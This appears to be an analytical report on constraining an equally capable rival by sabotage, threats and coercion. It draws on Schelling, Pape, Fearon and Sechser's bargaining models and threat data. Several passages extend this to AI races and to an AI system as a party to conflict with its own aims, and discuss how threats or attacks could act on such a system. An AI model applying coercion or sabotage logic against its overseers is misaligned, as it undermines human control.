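# Can a Rival as Capable as Oneself Be Constrained by Attack or Threat?

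## What it means to constrain a rival by attack or threat

Offensive constraint means trying to limit what a rival can do, or will choose to do, by attacking it, sabotaging its projects, cutting off its supplies or threatening it with harm. Examples include bombing weapons plants, blockading ports and refusing to sell advanced computer chips. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when two states that could each destroy the other had to work out what they could still achieve by force. Economists who study contests have since added a more general account.

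The hard case is a rival about as capable as the agent that fears it, a condition called parity. It arises in three settings. The first is rivalry between states in general, which supplies nearly all the historical evidence. The second is the race between states to build advanced AI, where some strategists fear that one state will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The third is a conflict in which an AI system might itself be a party, with its own aims and the ability to plan for them.

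### Constraint, defence and competition

A state that fears an enemy's missiles can build shelters or bomb the launchers. Building shelters is defence, because it protects the state without changing the enemy's arsenal. Bombing the launchers is offensive constraint. A threat to retaliate is also offensive constraint, even if the state making it wants only peace, because the threat acts on the enemy's choices and does not help the state withstand an attack.

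Outcompeting a rival also differs from constraining it by attack or threat. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) use "effort" for what a contestant spends to raise its own chance of winning and "sabotage" for what it spends to lower someone else's. For a cash register company, designing a better machine would be effort. In the 1890s the owner of the National Cash Register Company used sabotage, employing salesmen whose only job was to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders.

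The survey's basic model gives contestant *i* an expected payoff of

π<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>i</sub>(e, s) · Δw − c<sub>i</sub>(e<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>)

where w<sub>2</sub> is what a loser receives, Δw is the extra value of winning, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that *i* wins, given everyone's effort *e* and sabotage *s*. The last term is the cost of *i*'s own effort and sabotage, including the cost of hiding the sabotage and any punishment that follows. The contestants' chances add up to one, so damage to a rival raises the saboteur's own chance. An act of sabotage pays only if that rise, multiplied by Δw, exceeds the cost. An attack that lifts the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent is worth at most a tenth of the gap between winning and losing.

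The contestants in the formula need not be firms or states. The survey's examples include male satin bowerbirds, which wreck the decorated bowers of other males. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that most sabotage targets the most capable contestant, so a rival at or near parity is a natural target.

### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something directly and needs nobody's consent. Coercion hurts, or threatens to hurt, so that the other party chooses to comply. In his example from unarmed combat, a stunning blow disables a man regardless of what he wants, but it does not get him to jail. A "come-along" hold hurts him until he cooperates and walks there himself.

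Brute force has to overcome an opponent's strength, so the amount needed depends on how strong the opponent is, and two sides cannot both overpower each other. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which both sides can have at once. The United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other even though neither could conquer the other. Schelling added that a side's willingness to carry out a threat, and so the threat's credibility, still depends on how much the other side can hurt it in return. Parity therefore makes brute force unlikely to succeed, while coercion remains possible but dangerous.

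Coercion also requires that the party making the demand (the coercer) know what the other party (the target) values, and that the target understand what the coercer wants. Complying must be less bad for the target than the threatened harm. The target also needs what Schelling called assurance, the promise, spoken or not, that it will be spared if it complies. If it expects to be harmed either way, it has no reason to give in.

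For a threat to work, the target must above all have something to lose. Writing about cars at an intersection, Schelling observed, "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." This applies literally to AI. Wrecking a data centre stops the system running there whatever its goals, but a threat to wreck it can influence the system only if it foresees the damage and has goals the damage would set back.

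Cutting off supplies can be either coercion or brute force. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling recalls that in June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended on them completely, and the message worked. This was coercion because the French could end the pressure by complying. An embargo that a government maintains only to leave its rival with less is closer to brute force.

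### Deterrence and compellence

A threat can aim to keep a rival from doing something it has not yet done, which is deterrence, or to make it change or give up something, which Schelling named compellence. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver, who must decide whether to crash. To compel the parked driver to move, the next driver must build up so much speed that he can no longer stop, while leaving the parked driver just enough time to get out of the way.

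Compellence thus requires the party that wants the change to move first. That party must set a deadline and make a definite demand, because "go back" does not specify how far. It must be able to tolerate its own action until the target complies, and then stop it. Assurance is also harder than in deterrence, because a coercer that demands a mile of ground cannot easily show that it will not demand a second. A deterrer confirms its promise each day it holds its fire.

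In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) lists other reasons scholars expect compellence to be the harder task: giving in may invite further demands, it humiliates the target, and people resist losses more stubbornly than they pursue gains. Pfaff (2022) argues in *Coercing Fluently*, a US Army War College monograph, that fear of future demands makes even much weaker states resist. An equally capable rival has the same reason to resist and is far more able to do so.

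The boundary between deterrence and compellence depends on whose view of the status quo one accepts. In the 1950s Washington saw its threats against China as deterrence that protected Taiwan. Critics replied that, from Beijing's perspective, the threats were compellent because they forced China to accept the division of the country. Sechser settles such disputes by material facts, classifying a threat as compellent if compliance means changing something that already exists.

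By that test, a demand that a rival halt an AI programme already under way is compellence, even if the government making it calls it deterrence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that MAIM has a related weakness, because nobody has reliable indicators of when a rival is about to cross the critical threshold.

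### Denial and punishment

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape asked how military pressure changes a target's mind. It can work through punishment, which does the target more harm than its plan is worth, or through denial, which makes the plan fail. Pape uses "coercion" for what Schelling called compellence, but this report uses it for deterrence as well. British bombing of German civilians in the Second World War was punishment, and Pape counts the Allied bombing of Germany among the failures of coercion, despite the enormous damage.

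Pape's best-known illustration of denial is Vietnam, which he returned to in *Hammer and Anvil* in 2022. From 1965 to 1968, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam end the insurgency in the South. A similar campaign in 1972 brought the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations in the South for several years. The later bombing killed fewer civilians, so greater suffering cannot explain the difference. Pape attributes it to the North's shift from guerrilla war, which bombing could do little to disrupt, to a conventional invasion that American aircraft and the South Vietnamese army could stop. Two campaigns are weak evidence, especially since Washington's relations with China had also changed between them, but the comparison shows clearly what denial means.

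Pape concludes that coercion with conventional weapons works through denial, while coercion with nuclear weapons works through punishment, because no state can withstand nuclear punishment. Denial requires the coercer to be able to defeat its rival's plan, and that ability is in doubt when the two are equals. Pape also concedes that successful coercion usually takes almost as long, and costs almost as much, as fighting to the end. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, questions whether military coercion is fundamentally different from war. But a coerced state, unlike a defeated one, still has organised forces and chooses to stop fighting.

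### What "as capable" means

Capability may mean resources, technology, skill at planning and organising, or speed. In *Power Transitions*, Tammen, Kugler and colleagues (2000) measure a state's capability by its population, productivity and political capacity (its coherence and stability). Beckley objects in *The Power of Nations* that gross figures such as population and GDP are misleading, and instead subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets. Ashley Tellis, in an overview for NBR, a research institute on Asia, adds that countries differ in how well they turn raw resources into results, so an innovative country can quickly overtake a larger one.

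Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* raises the question of whether to compare rivals by rank, by the size of the gap between them or by their distance from the frontier. The answer varies by field. A small gap could matter a great deal in a race to a single decisive invention but might hardly matter in a long war of attrition.

Rivals can therefore be equal in one respect and unequal in another. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, *New York Times*, 2026) reported that Western experts put the leading American models around six months ahead of China's. The United States has a clear advantage in computer chips, and China has advantages elsewhere. One AI system might reason no better than its opponent but act many times faster.

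A rival that is equal overall can still be weaker in one area, and a coercer will look for that weakness. The rival may also have a particular strength that makes coercion fail. For example, a state with a modest economy and a secure nuclear arsenal matches a far richer rival in its ability to punish. Pape expects one nuclear superpower to try to coerce another only rarely, because neither can protect itself from retaliation.

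### What counts as success

An attack or threat has to be strong enough to change what the rival does. Brute force must destroy something the rival cannot do without. A threat must be what Pfaff calls credible and capable. This means the target must believe that the coercer would carry out the threat, and must expect to be worse off if that happens. The coercer seldom knows in advance how much pressure it will need, because rivals have reason to hide their strength and resolve, meaning how much they will endure before giving way.

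The effect also has to last. In the simple contest model, the game ends when one side wins the prize, but real rivals repair and rebuild. If sabotage sets a rival back one year and the saboteur needs two years to secure what it wants, the operation has failed, even if the attack itself went as planned.

The attacker must also gain more from the whole effort than it loses, counting both retaliation and the progress it gives up. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that resources used for sabotage produce nothing themselves, and that the possibility of sabotage leads contestants to put less into productive work.

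How demanding these requirements are depends on the goal:

- **Slowing a rival** asks the least. It needs no consent and no knockout blow, only a lasting handicap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes a current case: Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors under American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. The value of nine months depends on what the leader does with them.
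- **Stopping one project** asks for more. The attacker must find the project and either destroy every part that matters or persuade the rival to abandon it. A rival that starts again elsewhere has only lost time.
- **Removing a rival's ability to compete** means something close to total victory. Pape's example is Germany in early May 1945, when its government could no longer organise any concerted resistance. Against an equal, this goal assumes away the parity that made the problem hard.

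### Reasons to expect success and failure

The most general argument for offensive constraint is that it is easier to destroy than to create. Schelling makes it in the preface to *Arms and Influence*, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), where he observes that a house that took years of labour can burn down in an hour. An attacker also picks the time and place, while the defender has to guard everything at once. Large projects offer many places to attack. Lonergan, though sceptical about deterring AI development, notes that it relies on energy supplies, data centres and advanced chips, all of which a rival could credibly threaten. On this view, a target that is as strong as its attacker overall is still vulnerable, because the attacker needs to win at only one point.

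On the other side of the argument, Pape observes that the target usually values what is at stake more than the coercer does, and so accepts greater losses and risks to keep it. An equal can also spread out its facilities, find other suppliers, rebuild and strike back, each of which makes an attack less rewarding or more burdensome for the attacker. Both sides find it easier to destroy than to create, and the attacker's projects are as vulnerable as the target's, so an agent that starts sabotaging an equal has to expect sabotage in return.

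## Why a coercer cannot tell how much pressure will be enough

Only the target knows how much threatened harm would make it comply. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin wanted Finnish territory to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His demands included a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. His negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would concede, at one point gesturing at a map and asking repeatedly, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns would not cooperate, and Stalin attacked. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland eventually ceded more than he had first demanded.

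Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* opens with this episode and then models the choice Stalin faced. A larger demand brings the coercer more if the target accepts, but it makes refusal more likely.

### The largest demand a target will accept

Suppose the target owns something worth 1 to each side, and the coercer demands a share *x* of it. If the target accepts, the coercer receives *x* and the target keeps 1 − *x*. If the target refuses, they fight a war and the winner takes all of it. The coercer wins with probability *p*, which equals its share of the two sides' combined military power, so parity means *p* = 0.5. War reduces the coercer's payoff by c<sub>C</sub> and the target's by c<sub>T</sub>, whoever wins.

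On average, war is therefore worth *p* − c<sub>C</sub> to the coercer and 1 − *p* − c<sub>T</sub> to the target. The target accepts if what it keeps is at least as good as what it expects from fighting:

1 − x ≥ 1 − p − c<sub>T</sub>, which means x ≤ p + c<sub>T</sub>

If the coercer knows all these numbers, it demands exactly *p* + c<sub>T</sub>. The target accepts, and war never happens.

The costs are in the same units as the prize, so a cost of 0.1 means that war does damage worth a tenth of the prize. A side that cares little about the prize therefore has a high cost, even if it expects few casualties, and a low cost represents high resolve.

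The political scientist James Fearon had used the same basic set-up in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to ask why wars happen. In one example, two people must divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. As long as war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling, some peaceful division is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls the set of such divisions the bargaining range, which in Sechser's notation runs from *p* − c<sub>C</sub> to *p* + c<sub>T</sub>.

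Greater military power lets a coercer with full information demand more, but it does not make the coercer succeed more often. Such a coercer already accounts for the target's fear when deciding what to demand, so weak and strong coercers both get what they ask for.

### Choosing a demand without knowing the target's resolve

Suppose the target may be tough, with a low cost of war, or weak, with a high one. The coercer does not know which, but believes the target is tough with probability τ. Only two demands make sense. The safe demand, *p* + c<sub>tough</sub>, is the most a tough target will accept, and a weak target will accept it too. The risky demand, *p* + c<sub>weak</sub>, is the most a weak target will accept, but a tough target will fight instead. Any demand in between carries the same risk of war as the risky demand and brings in less.

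The safe demand gives the coercer *p* + c<sub>tough</sub> for certain. The risky demand gives it a war with probability τ and the larger prize otherwise, for an average of

τ(p − c<sub>C</sub>) + (1 − τ)(p + c<sub>weak</sub>)

Setting the two payoffs equal gives the cut-off:

τ* = (c<sub>weak</sub> − c<sub>tough</sub>) / (c<sub>C</sub> + c<sub>weak</sub>)

The coercer makes the risky demand if it thinks the target's probability of being tough is below τ*, and the safe demand otherwise. The numerator of τ* is how much more the coercer gets from a weak target by making the risky demand instead of the safe one. The denominator is how much better off the coercer is when the risky demand is accepted than when it fights a war.

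In an example with two equally strong rivals, war would do 0.1 of damage to the coercer, and 0.05 to the target if it is tough or 0.15 if it is weak. The safe demand, which either type of target would accept, is 0.55. The risky demand, which only a weak target would accept, is 0.65. The coercer does better with the risky demand if the chance that the target is tough is below 0.10 / 0.25, or 40 per cent. If the coercer puts that chance at 30 per cent, it expects 0.575 from the risky demand, which is more than the certain 0.55. At 50 per cent it expects only 0.525, so it makes the safe demand.

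To estimate how often threats fail, Sechser assumes every value of τ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The coercer then takes the risk in a fraction τ* of disputes, and in those disputes the target's average probability of being tough is τ*/2. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of τ*²/2, which is 8 per cent in the parity example.

The table compares this case with those of a stronger and a weaker coercer. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real states, and are chosen so that a more powerful coercer suffers less harm in war and inflicts more.

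| | Weaker coercer | Parity | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercer's chance of winning (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Coercer's cost of war | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Target's cost if tough / weak | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Safe demand | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Risky demand | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Cut-off (τ*) | 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Threats that fail | 2% | 8% | 16% |

The stronger coercer can demand much more than the coercer at parity, yet its threats fail twice as often. The chance of winning does not appear in the formula for the cut-off, so the whole effect comes through the costs of war. A strong coercer has lower costs, so it loses less if the target refuses. It also has more to gain from a weak target, because Sechser assumes that extra power multiplies both types' costs by the same factor, which widens the gap between tough and weak targets. The strong coercer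 therefore accepts a greater risk of refusal. Its average gain in these examples is still higher, at about 0.86 compared with 0.57 at parity.

More power therefore lets a coercer demand more, but it does not make threats succeed more often. Stalin's dealings with Finland fit this pattern. He was confident that he could easily beat the Finns, and although he moderated some demands, he would not settle for what they offered. Historical data are needed to tell whether threats in general fit the pattern.

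The result also holds in Fearon's version, where the target's cost of war can take any value instead of one of two. Suppose that, at parity, this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and that the coercer's own cost is 0.1. The coercer's best demand is then 0.55, which a quarter of possible targets would refuse. If the coercer's cost falls to 0.05, its best demand rises to 0.575 and the chance of refusal to 37.5 per cent. The coercer avoids all risk only if war would cost it at least 0.2, the most that war could cost the target. In this model, a rational coercer will often run a real risk of war even though it would prefer a settlement.

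### When a target would give up everything

Some demands leave the target with nothing, such as a demand that it abandon a weapons programme altogether. In the model this means *x* = 1, and the target accepts only if *p* + c<sub>T</sub> is at least 1. The condition for total concession is therefore

c<sub>T</sub> ≥ 1 − p

A coercer that is 90 per cent sure to win can make the target end its programme if war would cost the target at least a tenth of what the prize is worth. The required cost rises to half at parity, and to 70 per cent if the coercer has a 30 per cent chance of winning. In the parity example, the tough target's cost is 0.05 and the weak target's is 0.15, both far below the required 0.5. A coercer is therefore more likely to get an equal to limit a programme than to end it.

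These thresholds illustrate the model's logic and are not real-world measurements. They are also relative to the value the target places on the prize. A government that believes it needs a weapons programme to survive will value the programme so highly that the harm from even a destructive war may amount to less than half that value.

Nuclear retaliation could meet the condition at parity, but it also exposes a weakness of the model. Suppose war would do each of two equals damage worth 0.6. In the model, the target would then concede everything, because refusal automatically leads to war. But war would be worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 to the coercer, less than it would have if it dropped the demand, so the target has good reason to doubt the threat. Since the two sides are identical, either could also obtain everything by making its demand first. That result follows from the model's rules and doesn't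 show what one nuclear power can extract from another.

Sechser acknowledges other limits. The model treats war as a single lottery, with no choice of how much force to use and no bargaining once fighting begins. The target in the model cannot make a counter-offer, although Finland made several. Sechser notes that bargaining models are very sensitive to such rules, but a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which offers go back and forth, produces the same opening offer. The model also leaves out allies and other third parties, and it may not carry over to economic sanctions or cyberattacks. It is more useful for showing how a coercer's incentives change with power than for predicting what a particular threat will achieve.

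### Why a target does not reveal its resolve

Even if ignorance causes wars that both sides would rather avoid, Fearon explains, the coercer cannot remove that ignorance by asking the target what it would fight for, because the target gains by exaggerating. If the coercer demanded less from any target that claimed to be tough, every target would make the claim, and the coercer would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that in his model, if the target loses nothing by making a statement, the coercer makes the same demand whatever the target says, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

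His main example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders gave it little weight because they expected Russia to talk that way whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

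German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also concealed how strongly Germany backed Austria, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

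A state may also hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia did not realise how close Japan was to parity, so it misjudged how much it could refuse.

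Mistakes about strength do as much damage as mistakes about resolve, because the most a target will accept is the sum of *p* and c<sub>T</sub>. If the coercer believes that *p* is 0.5 and the target knows it is 0.4, even the safe demand of 0.55 in the parity example is too high, because a tough target would accept at most 0.45.

Fearon suggests that disagreements about strength may come less from secrecy than from the difficulty of predicting how a war would go. If so, two rivals could share all their information and still disagree about who would win. If secrecy were the main cause, leaders who saw an opponent stand firm should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

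The argument that words carry no information when a state loses nothing by saying them also has a limit. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, analyses a similar model in which both sides share the benefits of avoiding war, instead of one side dictating terms. In this model, a higher demand makes a state look more resolved, even though the state loses nothing by making it. A compromise offer makes the state look ready to concede still more, yet states still make such offers. This kind of signalling often lowers the chance of conflict. Equals are less able to dictate terms to each other, so the finding may apply to them better than Fearon's does.

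The coercer has its own reasons to hide its resolve. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) describes situations in which a state that is ready to fight acts as if it were not, because a clear threat would lead its opponent to prepare. Sometimes the opponent would have given in if it had known the threat was serious, so the coercer loses a chance to win without fighting in order to keep the advantage of surprise.

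Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power has grown. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hidden information and commitment problems both raise the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

### When giving in invites another demand

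So far the target has had to consider only one demand. If it expects another, it has a reason to refuse terms it would otherwise accept. Sechser adds a second dispute to the model and uses δ (delta) for its value today, allowing for the chance that it never happens. A target that accepts the risky demand in the first dispute has shown itself to be weak, so the coercer will ask for the larger amount again. A target that fights passes for tough, and the coercer will ask for less next time. Looking tough is therefore worth δ(c<sub>weak</sub> − c<sub>tough</sub>) to a weak target, and the coercer must reduce its first demand by that amount:

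x<sub>1</sub> = p + c<sub>weak</sub> − δ(c<sub>weak</sub> − c<sub>tough</sub>)

With the parity numbers and δ = 0.5, the most a weak target will accept falls from 0.65 to 0.60. If it gave up 0.65, it would keep 0.35 now and the equivalent of 0.175 later, or 0.525 in total. Fighting gives it an average of 0.35 now and 0.225 later, or 0.575, so it would rather fight a costly war than be known as weak. Fearon suggests that the same motive can lead a small nation, such as the Finns or the Chechens, to fight a war it expects to lose.

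A target's past behavior is an unreliable guide to how much pressure will be enough. In Sechser's model, tough and weak targets both accept a sufficiently small demand, so a record of giving in may only mean that earlier coercers asked for little. Threats even succeed more often in the model against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers ask less of them from the start. A target's refusal of a large demand is more informative, but the coercer has to fight a war to learn from it.

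Believable assurance would remove the weak target's reason to resist. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) supports this with data on more than 200 threats, in which targets gave in more readily when they did not expect future challenges. Scholars have only recently begun to give proper attention to what makes assurance believable, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021).

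Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states can show resolve more easily than they can show benign intentions. A leader who makes a public threat and means it loses nothing by having made it. Reassurance usually leaves even an honest state worse off, because cutting its forces or accepting an arms control agreement that favours its rival makes it more vulnerable to that rival and to others. A coercer facing an equal has little strength to give up in this way.

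### What costly signals can and cannot repair

A state that cannot show its resolve with words can do so with actions that a less resolute state would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of sending such a signal. A state sinks costs when it spends money or effort that it cannot recover, for example by fortifying a disputed border. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it doesn't follow through, for example when a leader makes a public pledge that voters will punish her for breaking. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s on how the United States could make its promises to defend others believable.

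Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of costly signal. Instalment costs are payments that a state commits itself to making in future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs are payments it has already made but can partly recover by carrying out its threat. In controlled experiments, all four kinds of signal made threats more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs had any effect when the costs were low.

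The most useful signals for a coercer come from the target. If the target's leaders stake their careers on holding a piece of territory, the coercer has some reason to lower its demand. But a signal informative enough to change the coercer's mind may itself make war more likely. Fearon points out that mobilising troops distinguishes resolved states from unresolved ones because it creates a real danger of war. In 1914, only a few such signals were enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to fighting. So the coercer may not learn what the target would have accepted until it is too late for the target to accept it.

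Signals can also reveal a lack of resolve. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force so easy for the United States to use that its threats reveal little about its resolve. Sechser replies in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that these threats clearly signal low resolve. When Washington threatened Libya in 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops. Qaddafi understood that the United States was unwilling to fight a long war, and he held out. Better communication would not have helped, because the American commitment really was limited.

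Unlike political signals, military signals also affect who would win a war. In *Military coercion in interstate crises* (2005), Slantchev shows that mobilisation both sinks costs, because the state must pay for it whatever happens, and ties hands, because it improves the state's chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser found that mobilising during a crisis makes compellent threats more effective. They attribute this to the shift in the local balance of power rather than to the political penalty for backing down.

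In the bargaining model, a shift in the balance is a change in *p*, the coercer's chance of winning. If the coercer mobilises and raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, the most that a tough target will concede rises from 0.55 to 0.65. If the target mobilises as well, which an equal is well placed to do, that figure falls again. The coercer must therefore estimate a threshold that both sides can move.

Slantchev's *Military Threats* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about power than Sechser does, partly because it lets states choose how much force to mobilise. In Sechser's model, the coercer takes its military strength as given and chooses only what to demand. Slantchev finds that powerful states can use military threats to obtain better terms while also lowering the risk of war. But such threats can be expensive. A state may have to assemble far more force than the issue seems to justify, and its leaders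 may decide that fighting would be cheaper than continuing to threaten. The expense is likely to be greater still against an equal that can match each addition.

Even a coercer that reads every signal correctly is taking a gamble. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's theory, compares explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the parity example, a coercer that correctly estimates a 30 per cent chance that its rival is tough should make the risky demand, even though doing so will lead to war three times in ten.

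## How often threats between states have worked

In the bargaining models, a stronger coercer asks for more but does not succeed more often. Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset makes it possible to compare that prediction with history. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state backed a demand with a threat of force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4 per cent.

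### Which threats the dataset counts

The dataset includes a threat only if one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser excluded threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists. He also left out cases in which a state seized territory and then warned the owner not to take it back, since the owner could comply by doing nothing. The dataset includes bluffs, and ultimatums that the threatening state hoped the other would reject, because leaders at the time could not reliably tell these from sincere threats.

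A threat counts as a success only if the target met all of the coercer's demands. A threat that led to war counts as a failure even if the coercer won, as the American-led coalition did after Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990. But the 41.4 per cent does include some cases in which the target gave in only after the coercer had used force. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) reanalysed the data in *Standoffs* and counted only threats that won full compliance without any force. They found a success rate of about 30 per cent.

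Such choices affect the measured success rate. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) cites three counts of American threats, which put the rate at 18, 29 and 31 per cent.

### Why stronger coercers succeeded less often

The table gives the share of threats that won full compliance under different conditions, using Sechser's original definition of success.

| Condition | Episodes | Full compliance |
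|---|---|---|
| Coercer spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Coercer spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Coercer had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Coercer had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Coercer made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Coercer made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Neither of the first two rows separates out equally matched states. A coercer that spent slightly more than its target is in the same row as one that spent fifty times as much. The rows therefore don't establish that parity, or even weakness, makes coercion easier.

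States also choose whom to threaten. Suppose a weak state has ten disputes with a stronger neighbour, which would give way in only two of them. If the weak state made threats in all ten, one-fifth would succeed. If it could roughly tell which two it would win, and made threats only in those and one other, two-thirds would succeed. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the cases that occur differ systematically from the cases that don't. The 47 coercers that spent less than their targets probably had unusually good reasons to expect success.

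The same process may leave some of strong states' easiest successes out of the data. A target that is sure to give way to a powerful neighbour may do so before the neighbour threatens it, so there is no threat to record.

States also choose how much to demand. The bargaining model predicts that a strong coercer will demand more, at a greater risk of refusal, which may explain its lower success rate. If a strong state demands a province and a weak one demands a village, their success rates are weak evidence of which has more influence.

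In nearly all of the 177 episodes without a nuclear advantage, the coercer had no nuclear weapons. The 45.8 per cent success rate for these episodes therefore mostly describes threats between non-nuclear states, not threats between two nuclear powers.

The gap between threats with and without a show of force is the largest in the table, which fits the theory that costly signals make threats believable. Selection may explain part of the gap, because a government that means its threat is more likely to move troops. The data give less support to the idea that democracies make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down. Threats by democracies succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time, and threats by other states 42.1 per cent.

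### What the data can show about equals

The 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of coercer and target, because states sometimes made threats jointly. Only 20 of these pairs consist of two major powers. Examples include Japan's demands on the Soviet Union in the 1930s, Germany's threats against Britain and France in 1939, and the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Sechser does not give a separate success rate for these 20 pairs. Not all of them were evenly matched, since the Soviet Union and France both ranked as major powers in 1956 even though the Soviet Union was stronger.

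Another 92 pairs consisted of two minor powers, and some of these pairs may have been more evenly matched. Eritrea and Yemen, for example, clashed over the Hanish Islands in 1995. But the success rate of threats between small states would be a poor guide to how often threats work between rivals that can each devastate the other.

*Standoffs* lists just seven cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Three count as successes: the Soviet demand that Britain leave the Suez Canal in 1956, and American demands that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and stop building a submarine base there in 1970. The four failures are three Soviet demands on China, two in 1969 and one in 1979, and India's demand in 2001 that Pakistan suppress terrorist groups.

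Two of these outcomes are disputable. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, judge that Britain very likely left Suez for reasons other than the Soviet threat. After minor fighting, China agreed to one of the 1969 demands, to hold talks on the border, so a looser definition of success would include that case. Between two and four of the seven threats worked, depending on how one counts these two cases.

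Coercers that outspent their targets failed almost two-thirds of the time, so superior strength does not guarantee success. Nuclear-armed states have sometimes given way to other nuclear-armed states. The data cannot be used to estimate how likely an equal is to comply with a given demand, because there are too few such cases and governments chose carefully which threats to make.

### Why targets resist stronger states

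Strength itself may cause some threats to fail, even if selection also plays a part. A target that fears a reputation for weakness will hold out unless the coercer asks for less or offers something in return. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that powerful coercers tend to underestimate how much conceding would damage the target's reputation, and so offer too little compensation. If this is right, a coercer only as strong as its target should make the mistake less often. The dataset fits the argument but does not test it directly, because it does not record what coercers believed about their targets.

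Cebul and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that the target expects more demands whatever it does. Greater power makes a coercer's threat more believable, because it is more likely to win a war. Greater power also makes its assurance that it will demand nothing more less believable, because it could just as easily make another threat next year. The theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

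They tested this in March 2018 with a survey experiment on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

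Participants then rated how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States complied. Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable on a five-point scale, and the assurance that China would not apply pressure after compliance about 0.2 points less believable. Because the effect on the threat was larger, participants were less willing to resist a stronger China. A record of keeping agreements made the assurance about a third of a point more believable, had no clear effect on the threat, and made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

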